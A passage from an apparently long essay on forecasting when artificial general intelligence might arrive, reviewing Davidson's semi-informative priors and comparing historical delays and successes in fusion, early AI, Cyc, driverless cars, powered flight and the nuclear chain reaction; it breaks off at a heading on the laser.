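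In the third definition, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute used to develop any AI system. To use this definition, he needs to know how much compute is worth compared with research. One piece of evidence is an OpenAI analysis, which found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given score on a well-known image-recognition test by a factor of 44 over seven years, or about five and a half halvings. If the total amount of AI research roughly doubled over the same period, one doubling of research was worth about five doublings of compute.

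That comparison gives a chance of about 11% by 2036. Davidson averages this with the results of three other approaches, which use rough estimates of the computation in a human brain or in animal evolution. In one, he assumes a 50% chance of AGI by the time developing a system takes as much computation as a brain performs in thirty years, which he puts at 10^24 operations. The three approaches give 12%, 18% and 22%. The two highest estimates count failures only from the point when developers use enough compute to run a brain-sized system for a couple of weeks, so they include hardly any past failures. His central estimate based on compute is 15%.

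His central estimates for 2036 were 4% when counting years, 8% when counting researcher-years and 15% when counting compute. To combine them, he gave each method an initial weight of 30% and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He then adjusted the weights to account for AGI not having been built by 2020, which reduced the weight of methods that had given it a high probability by then.

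Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI was about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Pessimistic inputs (a first-trial probability of 1/1000 and no weight on compute) lowered the 2036 figure to 1%, while optimistic inputs (1/100, heavy weight on compute and mostly later start dates) raised it to 18%. Davidson also calculated that the central 2036 estimate would fall from 8% to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025.

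If AGI might be impossible, greater optimism in 1956 can lead to a slightly lower forecast in 2020. Suppose someone starts with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and a first-trial probability of 1/10 if it is possible. Decades of failure are then so surprising that by 2020 the chance of impossibility has risen to 67%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is only 5.9%. Someone who starts with the same 20% but a first-trial probability of 1/100 ends up with a 6.3% chance of AGI by 2036.

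### What has happened to spending on compute

The compute figure depends on a forecast of how much developers will spend. The largest training run Davidson knew of in 2020 was for OpenAI's GPT-3, at about $4.6 million. His conservative assumption for the largest run by 2036 was $100 million of compute, and his aggressive assumption was $100 billion. On average, the four approaches gave an 11% chance of AGI by 2036 under the conservative assumption and 20% under the aggressive one. The central estimate of 8% for all methods together assumed that the largest run would use $1 billion of compute.

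Spending has grown much faster than the conservative assumption. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who writes that xAI trained its model Grok 4 on 200,000 specialised chips. If we assume that each chip rents for $2 an hour, they would cost $9.6 million a day. Eleven days of training Grok 4, which came out in 2025, would then exceed the $100 million that Davidson conservatively allowed for 2036, and three and a half months would exceed $1 billion. Spending is still far below the aggressive assumption, since the same chips would have to run for 28 years to use $100 billion of compute.

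This doesn't mean we should simply replace the 11% with something closer to 20%, because Davidson's method counts all the growth in compute since 2020 as a series of trials that have so far failed. The chance of success from here depends on how much further compute can grow, and growth may be harder from a billion dollars than it was from five million. If spending stopped growing tomorrow, only cheaper chips would add new trials.

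### Objections to the method

The most common complaint is that the first-trial probability is a guess. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines* calls the idea "useless" and doubts that it makes sense to speak of a first trial at all. Nobody in 1956 ran a test that might have produced AGI that year. Davidson answers that we can drop the idea of trials and use the inputs to describe how long we think AGI might take. On that reading, 1/300 means that someone in 1956 should have given even odds of AGI by about 2255, a claim people can at least debate.

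The figure is still a guess, though, and Davidson made it knowing that AGI had not arrived by 2020. If that knowledge lowered it, the method counts the same failures twice, a risk he has acknowledged.

The method's inputs are easy to confuse with its results. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the method, gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%, but that is his calendar-year result for 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would imply a 15% chance by 2036.

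Robin Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens with a complaint about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions through the text, so that even readers who trust the calculations have to search for the assumptions. In Davidson's report the calculations are easy to check, but he chose the weights on years, researchers and compute by intuition. He published an interactive tool so that readers could enter their own weights.

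The list of 11 technologies contains only successes. If we took their median of 75 years at face value, the first-trial probability would be 1/76 and the chance of AGI by 2036, seen from 2020, would be 10%. Davidson reduces the first-trial probability to 1/300, partly to allow for the missing failures, which lowers the chance to 4.2%. A reduction is clearly right, but its size is another guess because nobody has counted the failures. Davidson suggests counting them by listing goals that were as central to other fields as AGI is to AI and checking how many those fields achieved. He also proposes testing the method on the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter most in the twentieth century. Either project would probably improve the forecast more than further work on the mathematics.

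An academic who reviewed the report objected to using a single probability. We give heads a 50% chance if we know a coin is fair, and we may do the same for a coin we know nothing about, but we are much less sure of the second figure. The reviewer preferred to keep several probabilities, each with its own degree of confidence, and to ask what someone should do in light of them. Davidson replied that averaging them is fine for people who want the best result on average, and that it made sense to begin with the simplest version. But a government that mainly wants to avoid being caught unprepared might plan around the 18% rather than the 8%.

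The method also assumes that every trial has the same chance of success and that we learn nothing from a failure about how close the next attempt will come. But research builds on earlier research, so AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1970, while the formula gives the first year the highest chance. Davidson responds by dividing AGI into several independent parts, all of which researchers must solve. He keeps the chance of success in the first century at 25%, so this version moves probability from the early years to later ones. The chance by 2036 then rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two parts, and to 6.9% with a hundred. In versions where the parts must be solved in a fixed order, the chance for each year is also within a factor of two of the original after about fifty years.

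These results are so similar because Davidson assumes no knowledge of how many parts remain. In 2020 researchers might have been missing one part or fifty. Knowing the number can change the forecast drastically. In one of his examples, where each part follows Laplace's rule, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20% if one part is missing, 4% if two are missing and 0.8% if three are.

Those low figures depend on the parts being independent of one another. If researchers had quickly solved 997 parts out of 1,000, the last three would still count as hard under this model, only because they had gone unsolved since 1956. Most people would take the 997 successes as a sign that the rest will be solved too, though they might be wrong if the last three are unsolved because they are a different kind of problem.

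## Cases where progress was slower than expected, and why

Davidson's formula counts every failed year the same way, whatever the cause. But the cause matters when we compare AI with other technologies. A project that ran late because its steel parts took sixteen years to make is weak evidence about software, whereas a delay that happened because the founders had the wrong idea could also happen in AI.

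### Overruns in projects with a known method

The best data on delays comes from ordinary projects such as railways, dams and computer systems, much of it collected by Flyvbjerg and his colleagues. Saïd Business School's *How large are megaprojects* describes a sample of 3,022 projects, of which 27% kept to their budget, 2.8% kept to both budget and schedule, and 0.2% also delivered the promised benefits. The share that meets both budget and schedule varies by sample, and strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* puts it at 8.5% for the projects in a book by Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner. PMI's *What You Should Know about Megaprojects and Why* reports that nine in ten very large projects go over budget, and that overruns have stayed high for the 70 years with comparable data.

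Information technology (IT) projects differ in that a few very large overruns raise the average. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compared the final cost with the estimate for 4,677 of the 5,392 projects in its dataset. The median project cost what its planners had estimated, and projects finished under budget about as often as over it, but on average a project cost 1.8 times its estimate. The worst overrun was on a small job to customise workflow software, which had a budget of $1,500 and cost $425,000. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) found a similar pattern in an older sample of 1,471 projects. The average overrun was 27%, but one project in six went over budget by 200% on average and over schedule by almost 70%.

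Statisticians call this a fat tail. Under the curve that Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted to the 2022 data, the share of projects that cost at least x times their estimate is proportional to x^(−1.3) for x above 2. So of the projects that cost at least double their estimate, about one in twenty costs at least twenty times its estimate. If overruns followed a bell curve, projects like that would practically never happen. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2026) later compared IT with 22 other types of project and found that IT had the fattest tail. The tail it estimated is so fat that the average overrun has no stable value and tends to keep rising as researchers add projects to the sample.

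The 2022 paper suggests that software projects fare worse than tunnels because the parts of an IT system depend on one another. In its computer simulation, a problem in one component could set off problems in the components connected to it, and some of these chain reactions caused huge overruns. The 2026 paper adds that IT systems are often one-off designs and that managers commit to them too hastily. Whatever the explanation, projects with nothing physical to build can still have extreme overruns.

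All these figures come from projects whose planners already had a design when they committed the money. They can help us estimate how far a builder will miss a budget, but not how long a field will take to find a method that works, or how often fields never find one. To estimate those, we have to look at individual cases, which are fewer and messier.

### Controlled fusion

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. The best-known early forecast of fusion power came from the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha in August 1955, when he was president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva. TIME reported that he expected fusion to produce useful electric power by 1975 and considered this a conservative estimate.

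The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, attributes a weaker claim to Bhabha, that within twenty years someone would find a method for the controlled release of fusion energy. The agency argues that this came true in some sense. By 1975 physicists could hold a very hot gas, or plasma, inside a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine with powerful magnets, and could detect neutrons from fusion. Bhabha was either roughly right or more than fifty years too early, depending on what we count as success.

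American officials made a much more careful forecast two decades later. ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), from the US Energy Research and Development Administration, contains five schedules for a demonstration power station, and each depends on funding:

| Level of effort | When a demonstration power station might run |
|---|---|
| Maximum effective effort | Around 1990 |
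| Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s |
| Aggressive | 1998 (the reference schedule) |
| Moderately expanding | Early 21st century |
| Research at an arbitrary level | Possibly never |

Fusion planners estimated the total cost at about $15 billion in 1978 dollars. Congress passed a law based on the plan in 1980, but the government never carried it out, and budgets fell during the 1980s and 1990s. By 1990 the United States had spent about $11 billion on fusion since research began, compared with the 1976 estimate of about $36 billion for the whole programme (both in 1990 dollars). Congress provided 40% less for the 1996 budget than the Department of Energy had requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*.

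Supporters of fusion can therefore fairly say that the plan was never wrong, because nobody met its conditions, but this doesn't show that the money would have been enough. In 1979 the GAO, the US government's auditor, concluded that fusion was still in the basic research phase and faced formidable problems in physics and engineering. It also warned against assuming that researchers had identified all the problems they would meet.

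ITER is better evidence of what happens when fusion gets funding. It is an experimental tokamak in southern France, and its partners are China, Europe, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reports that the estimated cost rose from €5 billion in 2001 to about €15 billion in 2010, and that the latest delay will add another €5 billion. The planned date for first plasma moved from 2016 to 2019, then to 2020, 2025 and 2034.

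The last of those moves is a smaller setback than it looks. ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) explains that the plasma planned for 2025 would have been a brief, low-energy test, whereas the machine will be much more complete when it starts in 2034. The target date for full magnetic energy slipped by only three years, to 2036, and the date for operation with the fuel needed for high power slipped by four, to 2039. ITER blames the delays on the pandemic, new kinds of components that were harder to make than expected, quality problems that required repairs, and overly optimistic planning.

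These problems take years to fix because the parts are enormous. Europe's five sections of ITER's steel vacuum vessel required more than two million hours of work and 750 kilometres of welding, according to OKDIARIO's *Europa tardó 16 años en fabricar su parte de la cámara* (2026). The last section arrived in October 2026, after sixteen years of manufacturing. By then workers had lowered into place six of the nine modules of the machine's core, and they expect to install the last in mid-2027.

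The biggest success came from a different kind of machine, the National Ignition Facility in California, which fires lasers at a pellet of fuel. In December 2022 it became the first site to achieve ignition, according to Power Magazine's *Research Brings Results in Search for ‘Holy Grail’ of Clean Energy*. The lasers delivered about 2 megajoules to the target and fusion released about 3. But the lasers had drawn roughly 300 megajoules from the grid, so the experiment was still far from a working power station.

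In August 2026 it was still the only machine to have passed that threshold, according to *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026). Shankland works for Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company that has more than 1,000 people, has raised $4 billion, and hopes its tokamak, SPARC, will be next. In 2021 the company was aiming to produce net energy in 2025. In July 2026 its chief executive said SPARC was about 80% complete but gave no finishing date, according to Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*. The company expects to start the machine within months, which would still be much faster than ITER.

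People have long joked that fusion is thirty years away and always will be. Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, gives a more exact version based on sixty years in the field. When the research programmes were ten years old, the reactor was expected to be ten years away, and when they were twenty years old, it was expected to be twenty years away. This closely matches Laplace's rule, which gives even odds of success within the next n + 1 years after n years of failure.

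Takeda (2023) reviewed expert expectations since 1985 and found that fusion seemed to get further away until the 2000s and then closer again. Takeda later told Gizmodo that the expected wait had fallen from 28.3 years to 17.8 over about two decades. Because the wait shortened by less than the time that had passed, the expected date still slipped by nearly ten years.

### Earlier AI programmes

The founders of AI were even more optimistic. In their 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, they asked for $13,500 and suggested that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer. In 1957 Herbert Simon, speaking also for Allen Newell, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI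 would be substantially solved within a generation.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, forty years after Simon's first forecast. The delay was partly due to the number of possibilities a chess program has to consider. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so looking four moves ahead, counting both players, involves 35^4 possibilities, or about 1.5 million. Looking eight moves ahead involves more than 2 trillion. Programmers found ways to skip most of these, but they also had to wait for far faster computers. Many early AI programs had the same problem. They worked on small puzzles, and researchers expected them to work on large ones with some improvement, but the number of possibilities grew much faster than the size of the puzzle.

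Machine translation failed for a different reason. In 1954 researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed a computer translating more than sixty Russian sentences into English, and its backers expected practical translation within three to five years. But the program had a vocabulary of only 250 words, and the team had chosen the sentences. Many words in ordinary text change meaning depending on the subject, so adding more words and rules didn't solve the problem. In 1966 an official committee saw no immediate prospect of useful machine translation, and American funding collapsed after about $20 million of spending.

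Later programmes had much more money. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the **Fifth Generation project**, a ten-year effort to build a new kind of computer that would reason with logical rules. The computer was meant to make up to a billion logical inferences per second, hold conversations in ordinary language, and translate between languages with 90% accuracy. Computer companies lent researchers to a central institute in Tokyo, which grew from about forty people to around a hundred. The government spent about $400 million.

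The engineers built working machines with hundreds of processors that roughly reached the lower end of their speed target. But the machines could not converse or translate as planned. Ordinary computers had also become faster and cheaper every year, so companies had little reason to buy special hardware for logic. When the project ended in 1992, the ministry offered its software free to anyone.

**Cyc** began in 1984 at a research consortium in Texas that American companies had set up partly in response to the Japanese project. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, believed that AI programs failed because they lacked common sense. For example, a program might not know that a person in Paris cannot also be in Rome, or that milk spills when someone tips the glass. He planned to have people write such facts in a logical language for about ten years, after which Cyc would know enough to learn the rest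 by reading.

Lenat kept working on Cyc until his death in 2023, but it never reached the stage of learning mainly on its own. Yuxi Liu, who studied the project's archives, estimates that it took about $200 million and 2,000 person-years and produced 30 million statements. Language models have since learned much of the same everyday knowledge from ordinary text, without anyone writing it down as rules.

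Cyc ended up with far more statements than its founder, Lenat, had first thought necessary, but the promised change did not come. Lenat's supporters could argue that fifty people were too few, but the number of statements suggests the problem was the method rather than the effort.

### Driverless cars

Google began working on driverless cars in 2009, and by 2012 its cars had covered 300,000 miles under computer control without an accident. That September its co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for ride services by 2021, and Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 Musk predicted that more than a million robotaxis would be on the road the following year.

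Ford closed its driverless-car venture in 2022, and Tesla missed both of Musk's dates. Google's project, by then a separate company called Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public in October 2020, three years later than Brin had predicted, and only in part of the Phoenix area. The delay has been considerably longer in most of the country.

Ordinary driving turned out to be easier than handling the enormous number of rare situations a car can meet, such as a mattress falling from a truck or a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

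A hypothetical example shows why rare situations take so long to deal with. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of situation that a self-driving car can't handle, and it meets each kind once every ten million miles on average. It will then meet one of them about every 10,000 miles, which is less than a year's driving for a typical American. If engineers test the car for a million miles and fix every problem they find, it will have met only about 95 of the 1,000 kinds, and it will still meet one it can't handle about every 11,000 miles. Meeting half of the kinds would take about seven million miles, and meeting 90% would take about 23 million.

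Even a driverless car with no remaining faults would have to be driven a very long way to show that it was safer than a human driver. The United States has about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated that a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was lower. Cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 5% chance of covering that distance without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover it.

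A fleet of 3,000 cars driving at the same rate would need only five months, and Waymo's is now about that size. After years of slow progress, its service has grown quickly. Weekly paid rides rose from 50,000 in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026 (Liberal.gr, *Waymo*). By September 2026 the company was operating in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

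In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, its busiest month there (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). But its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger, which makes each ride more expensive to provide. The service is also still small. Even at 500,000 rides a week, Waymo would provide about one ride for every 500 trips that Uber completed in 2025.

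Rare situations still cause trouble for Waymo's cars. Liberal.gr mentions federal investigations into how they behave around school buses, and cars stuck in San Francisco that police or firefighters occasionally have to move. So a technology can be very useful and spreading fast while its builders are still working on situations they have known about for years.

### Which causes of delay apply to software

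Two of these three cases, Cyc and the driverless car, are AI. Both progressed more slowly than expected, even though Cyc was software and most of the driverless car's difficulties were in its software. The fact that software is easy to change is therefore not enough to show that AI will be an exception. But the five main causes of delay don't all apply equally to a program that researchers can test in minutes.

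Slow and costly physical tests explain much of the delay in fusion. Nobody will know whether ITER works as intended until the 2030s, and repairing a faulty magnet could take years. AI has much less of this problem because programmers can fix a mistake and test again within hours, but two kinds of AI test are slow. Training a large model can take months, and some small experiments give misleading results about what will happen at that scale. Tests of long tasks also take time, since a ten-minute test can't show whether a program can manage a building site for a year.

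Rare failures can delay software as much as they delay other technologies. Simulation helps, since a computer can test a self-driving car over millions of virtual miles overnight, but it can only include situations that its designers have thought of or that their data contains. How much rare failures matter depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An AI system that writes first drafts of advertisements can be useful even if one in twenty is bad, because someone will read them before they go out. A system that runs a company's payroll without supervision needs to be far more reliable. AGI has to handle virtually all cognitive work, including payroll, so its builders can't avoid the problem by choosing only tasks where mistakes do little harm.

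Quick tests are least helpful when the basic approach is wrong, because they help a team improve its method but may not reveal that another method would have been better. For decades, Lenat's team could ask Cyc a question and get an answer almost immediately. Each wrong answer looked like a missing fact, so they added the fact. No single test could show that writing facts down by hand would never be enough. The Fifth Generation's engineers had a similar problem, because they could measure how many inferences their machines drew per second, and that number kept improving.

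This cause may be less serious when many groups try different methods, because one can succeed while the others are stuck. A wrong approach is also sometimes hard to distinguish from one that is merely too early. In 1958, Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated a simple neural network, the ancestor of today's AI systems, but computers were far too slow to show what larger networks could do. Fusion researchers also had to wait for other people's inventions. SPARC depends on a type of superconducting magnet that nobody could have built in 1976.

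Lack of money is a more doubtful explanation, because supporters of a failed project can nearly always say it needed more. The explanation is more convincing for fusion than for most projects because its planners specified in advance how much they would need. In AI, governments cut funding after early forecasts failed, so the lack of money was partly a result of slow progress as well as a cause. Unlike tokamak builders, software researchers can also keep working on a small budget. But if the best AI systems need ever more expensive computers, that advantage disappears, and a few investors losing confidence could cause a long delay.

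Regulation caused less of the delay than people often suppose. The French nuclear regulator briefly halted ITER's assembly in 2022 over radiation shielding, but that was one interruption in a delay of many years. In October 2023, California suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding the service the following year. California was responding to the kind of rare failure that had already been holding the technology back. Developers can build most software without a permit, so rules are more likely to delay the use of AI in medicine or transport than its invention. That could change if governments required licenses to train large models.

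### Which delays people remember

One could turn these cases into a correction factor by dividing the time each goal took by the time its forecaster allowed. Kahneman and Tversky's suggestion to compare overruns instead of dates lends some support to this approach.

| Forecast | Time allowed | What happened | Time taken ÷ time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion | 10 years | Deep Blue beat the champion after 40 years | 4 |
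| Bhabha, 1955: fusion will produce useful power | 20 years | No fusion power station after 71 years | More than 3.5 |
| Simon, 1965: machines will do any work a man can do | 20 years | Not achieved after 61 years | More than 3 |
| ERDA, 1976: a demonstration fusion power station | 22 years | Not achieved after 50 years, without the planned funding | More than 2.2 |
| Brin, 2012: ordinary people will use driverless cars | 5 years | Public service in part of one city after 8 years | 1.6 |

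The table includes only cases that were late, so the ratios were bound to be above 1. They show how large a delay can be, but they don't measure the typical delay, so they aren't a reason to multiply AI forecasts by about three.

Hard technologies would look easier if we counted the successes, which are easier to forget than famous delays. The Human Genome Project started in 1990 with a fifteen-year plan and finished in 2003, two years early and under budget, yet people rarely cite it when arguing about whether big science runs late. The typical IT project in the 2022 data also met its budget, but projects like that get little coverage.

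People forget cautious forecasts too, so quoting only Bhabha and Simon makes their fields look more foolish than they were. At the 1955 conference where Bhabha made his prediction, Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, called fusion a problem "unprecedented in difficulty" and would not guess when anyone would solve it, according to the newspaper report *Harnessing H-Power*. The computer scientists in Michie's 1973 poll were also less optimistic than Simon. Nearly all expected human-level machines to be more than ten years away, and many said fifty years or more.

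Leaving out abandoned projects has the opposite effect, making hard technologies look easier. The 2022 IT data excludes cancelled projects because organisations rarely keep final figures for them, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues expect those projects did worse. In the 1980s, Britain and the United States responded to Japan's computing programme with large ones of their own, budgeted at about £350 million and $1 billion. Far fewer people remember these than Japan's, although the American one included an early driverless vehicle. Thousands of small research projects also ended without anyone announcing a failure.

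Nobody knows which of these omissions is larger, so we can't estimate a base rate from famous cases. They are better evidence about causes, because one clear example is enough to show that a certain kind of delay can happen to software.

A list of forecasts made all at once would be a fairer test, since nobody could have picked them for how they turned out. Simon's 1957 talk contains a short one. Besides the chess champion, Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would prove an important new mathematical theorem, that one would write music of considerable aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for some sixty years. People still argue about the music, and most psychologists never adopted computer programs as their theories. None of the four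 predictions clearly came true on time, and the two that are easiest to check, chess and the theorem, came true about thirty years late.

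## Cases where a small group succeeded quickly, and why

Very small groups developed some hard technologies much faster than fusion or driverless cars have progressed. The usual examples are powered flight, the nuclear chain reaction and the laser. These famous successes can't give us a base rate, and neither can the famous delays. But they can show what a small group needs, as long as we also look at the groups that lost and at how much work remained after the first success.

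### Powered flight

Wilbur and Orville Wright, two bicycle makers from Dayton, Ohio, started experimenting with flight in 1899 and flew a powered aeroplane on 17 December 1903. Their best-known rival, Samuel Langley, headed the Smithsonian Institution. He had worked on aerodynamics for 17 years and had a $50,000 grant from the War Department, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Nine days before the Wrights flew, his Aerodrome plunged into the Potomac River seconds after launch. *Winning Without Subsidies* (Grinder and Cooper, 2017) cites the historian David McCullough's figure of less than $1,000 for the Wrights' total spending on their machine, while Langley spent about seventy times as much.

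Bradshaw and Lienert's *The Invention of the Airplane* compares the Wrights with the whole field. Inventors built and tested at least 100 designs between 1799 and 1909. Most of them built a complete aircraft, took it outside and measured how far it flew. But a flight of 80 feet doesn't show which part to change, because the wings may have given too little lift, the tail may have been in the wrong place, or the wind may have dropped. Inventors often replaced a fairly good craft with one that couldn't fly at all.

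There were also far too many possible aircraft to test in this way. Bradshaw and Lienert list nine features that early inventors varied, such as the number, angle and shape of the wings, and multiply the options to get 12,960,000 designs. If an inventor could settle each feature separately, the options would add up instead of multiplying, and 126 tests would cover them all. Features affect one another, so the reduction is never that large, but the Wrights achieved much of it by treating control, lift and propulsion as separate problems and finding a cheap test for each.

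The Wright brothers began by working out how to control an aircraft. In 1899 they built a kite with a five-foot wingspan and wings they could twist, and found that twisting the wings stopped it from rolling sideways. They used the same method in every aircraft they built for the next ten years.

Lift was harder. The brothers flew their 1900 and 1901 gliders mainly as unmanned kites, measuring the pull with a spring balance, and got far less lift than they expected. On the way home in 1901, Wilbur told Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. *The 1901 Wright Wind Tunnel* points out that at one glider a year, they might have needed several lifetimes to find a good wing. So they built a wind tunnel and tested small metal wings in it. According to NASA, they made 100 to 200 of these and, after some quick tests, carefully measured the few dozen most promising. Bradshaw and Lienert write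 that the brothers measured fifty designs in three weeks.

The tunnel gave them a much better wing for their 1902 glider, the first aircraft that a pilot could control in all three directions of rotation. They flew it more than 300 times that year according to NASA, or nearly a thousand according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Wright Brothers, 1902*. Either way, they had a lot of practice before they added an engine. They then went back to the wind tunnel to design propellers.

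Langley had also worked in small steps for years. But after successful tests of a quarter-size model in August 1903, he and the pilot, Charles Manly, went straight to a full-size machine with changes they had no way to test, according to Pilotfriend's *Samuel P. Langley and the Aerodrome*. The machine crashed on both launches.

Bradshaw and Lienert also check the popular explanations for the Wrights' success against the inventors who failed. The brothers worked as a team, but so did the Voisins in France. They had little money, but so did most of their competitors. They learned to glide before adding an engine and were good at building light, strong frames, but the same was true of the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal. The only two differences left are the Wrights' emphasis on active control by the pilot and their habit of testing one problem at a time. This comparison is more convincing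 than a list of the winners' virtues, but with only one winning team it is hard to tell whether they succeeded because of their method or because of unusual talent.

The Wrights also relied heavily on other people's work. A century earlier, the English engineer George Cayley had described an aircraft with fixed wings for lift and separate propulsion. Octave Chanute had adapted a bridge builder's truss to strengthen biplanes, and petrol engines had become available. Meyer's *The Airplane as an Open-Source Invention* (2013) describes a field whose members shared their results in letters, clubs and journals, and treated hundreds of patents as publications rather than as property. The Wrights succeeded four years after they began in 1899, when the field had been at work for more than a hundred years. Forecasters should count from Cayley to estimate how long a technology takes, and from 1899 to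 estimate how much a small team can add near the end.

### The nuclear chain reaction

In the autumn of 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then living in London, thought of a way to release energy from atoms on a large scale. If a neutron (an uncharged particle found in the nucleus of most atoms) could split an atom and release two more neutrons, those two could split two more atoms, and so on. Szilard applied for a patent the following spring but didn't know which element would work. First beryllium and later indium seemed promising, but neither worked. After five years Szilard gave up and wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

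Before the letter arrived, Szilard heard that the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had split uranium in Berlin. His idea had been correct, but he couldn't use it until someone else found an element that worked.

A chain reaction also needs enough material in the right arrangement, because most neutrons never split another atom. Some escape through the surface, and other atoms absorb some of the rest. What matters is the average number of new splits that each split causes, which physicists call k. Suppose 1,000 atoms split at the start, and follow the reaction for 1,000 generations:

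| Value of k | Splits per generation after 1,000 generations |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | Practically none |
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 1.01 | About 21 million |

Criticality is the point at which k equals 1. The reaction dies out below that point and grows above it until something stops it, so a tiny change in k can make an enormous difference to the result. Builders can cross the threshold by adding more of the same material, because a larger pile has less surface for its volume and loses a smaller share of its neutrons.

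The approach to criticality gives some warning. If a steady source feeds neutrons into a pile that is still below the threshold, the reaction multiplies them by 1/(1 − k), which is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. The builders can watch this number climb and predict when the pile will reach criticality. So if AI is like criticality, a sudden outcome can still follow a gradual and measurable approach.

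Money came slowly at first. In July 1939 Szilard suggested using graphite to slow neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a test might take 50 tons of graphite and 5 tons of uranium and cost around $35,000, and the US Army and Navy both declined to pay for it. The first government money, $6,000, came in February 1940, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

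A fairly small group can succeed quickly and still go far over its first budget. On 2 December 1942, in a squash court at the University of Chicago, the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi and a team of scientists started a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in a pile of graphite and uranium. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne's Nuclear Science and Technology Legacy* counts 49 scientists, and Steeves (2021), in *Celebrating the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction from 1942*, counts 43. The pile produced half a watt, too little to light an ordinary bulb. It contained about 385 tons of graphite and cost about $1 million, according to Atomic Archive's *Chicago Pile One (CP-1)*. That was nearly eight times the graphite and almost thirty times the cost estimated in 1939, although the earlier cost figure covered only materials.

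### From the chain reaction to the bomb

Turning the chain reaction into a weapon took a far larger organisation. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, had 125,310 employees at its peak in June 1944, according to *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). Workers kept leaving and being replaced, so the total was much higher. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on it by August 1945, roughly one in 250 Americans. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, accounted for a couple of thousand at most.

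Most of the others built and ran factories. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that the Hiroshima bomb needed. It behaves almost exactly like ordinary uranium in chemical reactions, so the plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee had to separate the two by their slight difference in weight. Reactors at Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, the other possible fuel. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks down the spending to the end of 1945:

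| Where the money went | Cost in dollars of the time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, mainly separating uranium | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford, making plutonium | $390 million | 21% |
| Raw materials | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% |
| Overheads and heavy-water plants | $64 million | 3% |
| Total | $1,890 million | 100% |

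The bomb cost nearly 2,000 times as much as Fermi's pile and took about 10,000 times as many people. The second ratio is somewhat inflated, because the count of scientists in Chicago leaves out the people who purified the graphite and uranium. Even so, the difference is too large for it to be true that a few physicists built the bomb, though a few did discover that it was possible. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

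Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) uses this point to explain why Germany came nowhere near a bomb. German physicists made mistakes but were not very far behind in their understanding. They lacked a programme of industrial production, and Wellerstein considers this far more important than any misunderstanding about chain reactions.

People who say that a small group could build advanced AI should therefore specify whether they mean the discovery or the product. AGI counts as a product because its definition includes a condition on cost. A program that could think as well as an accountant but cost a million dollars an hour to run would be more like a discovery, as Fermi's first reactor was when it produced half a watt.

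### The laser

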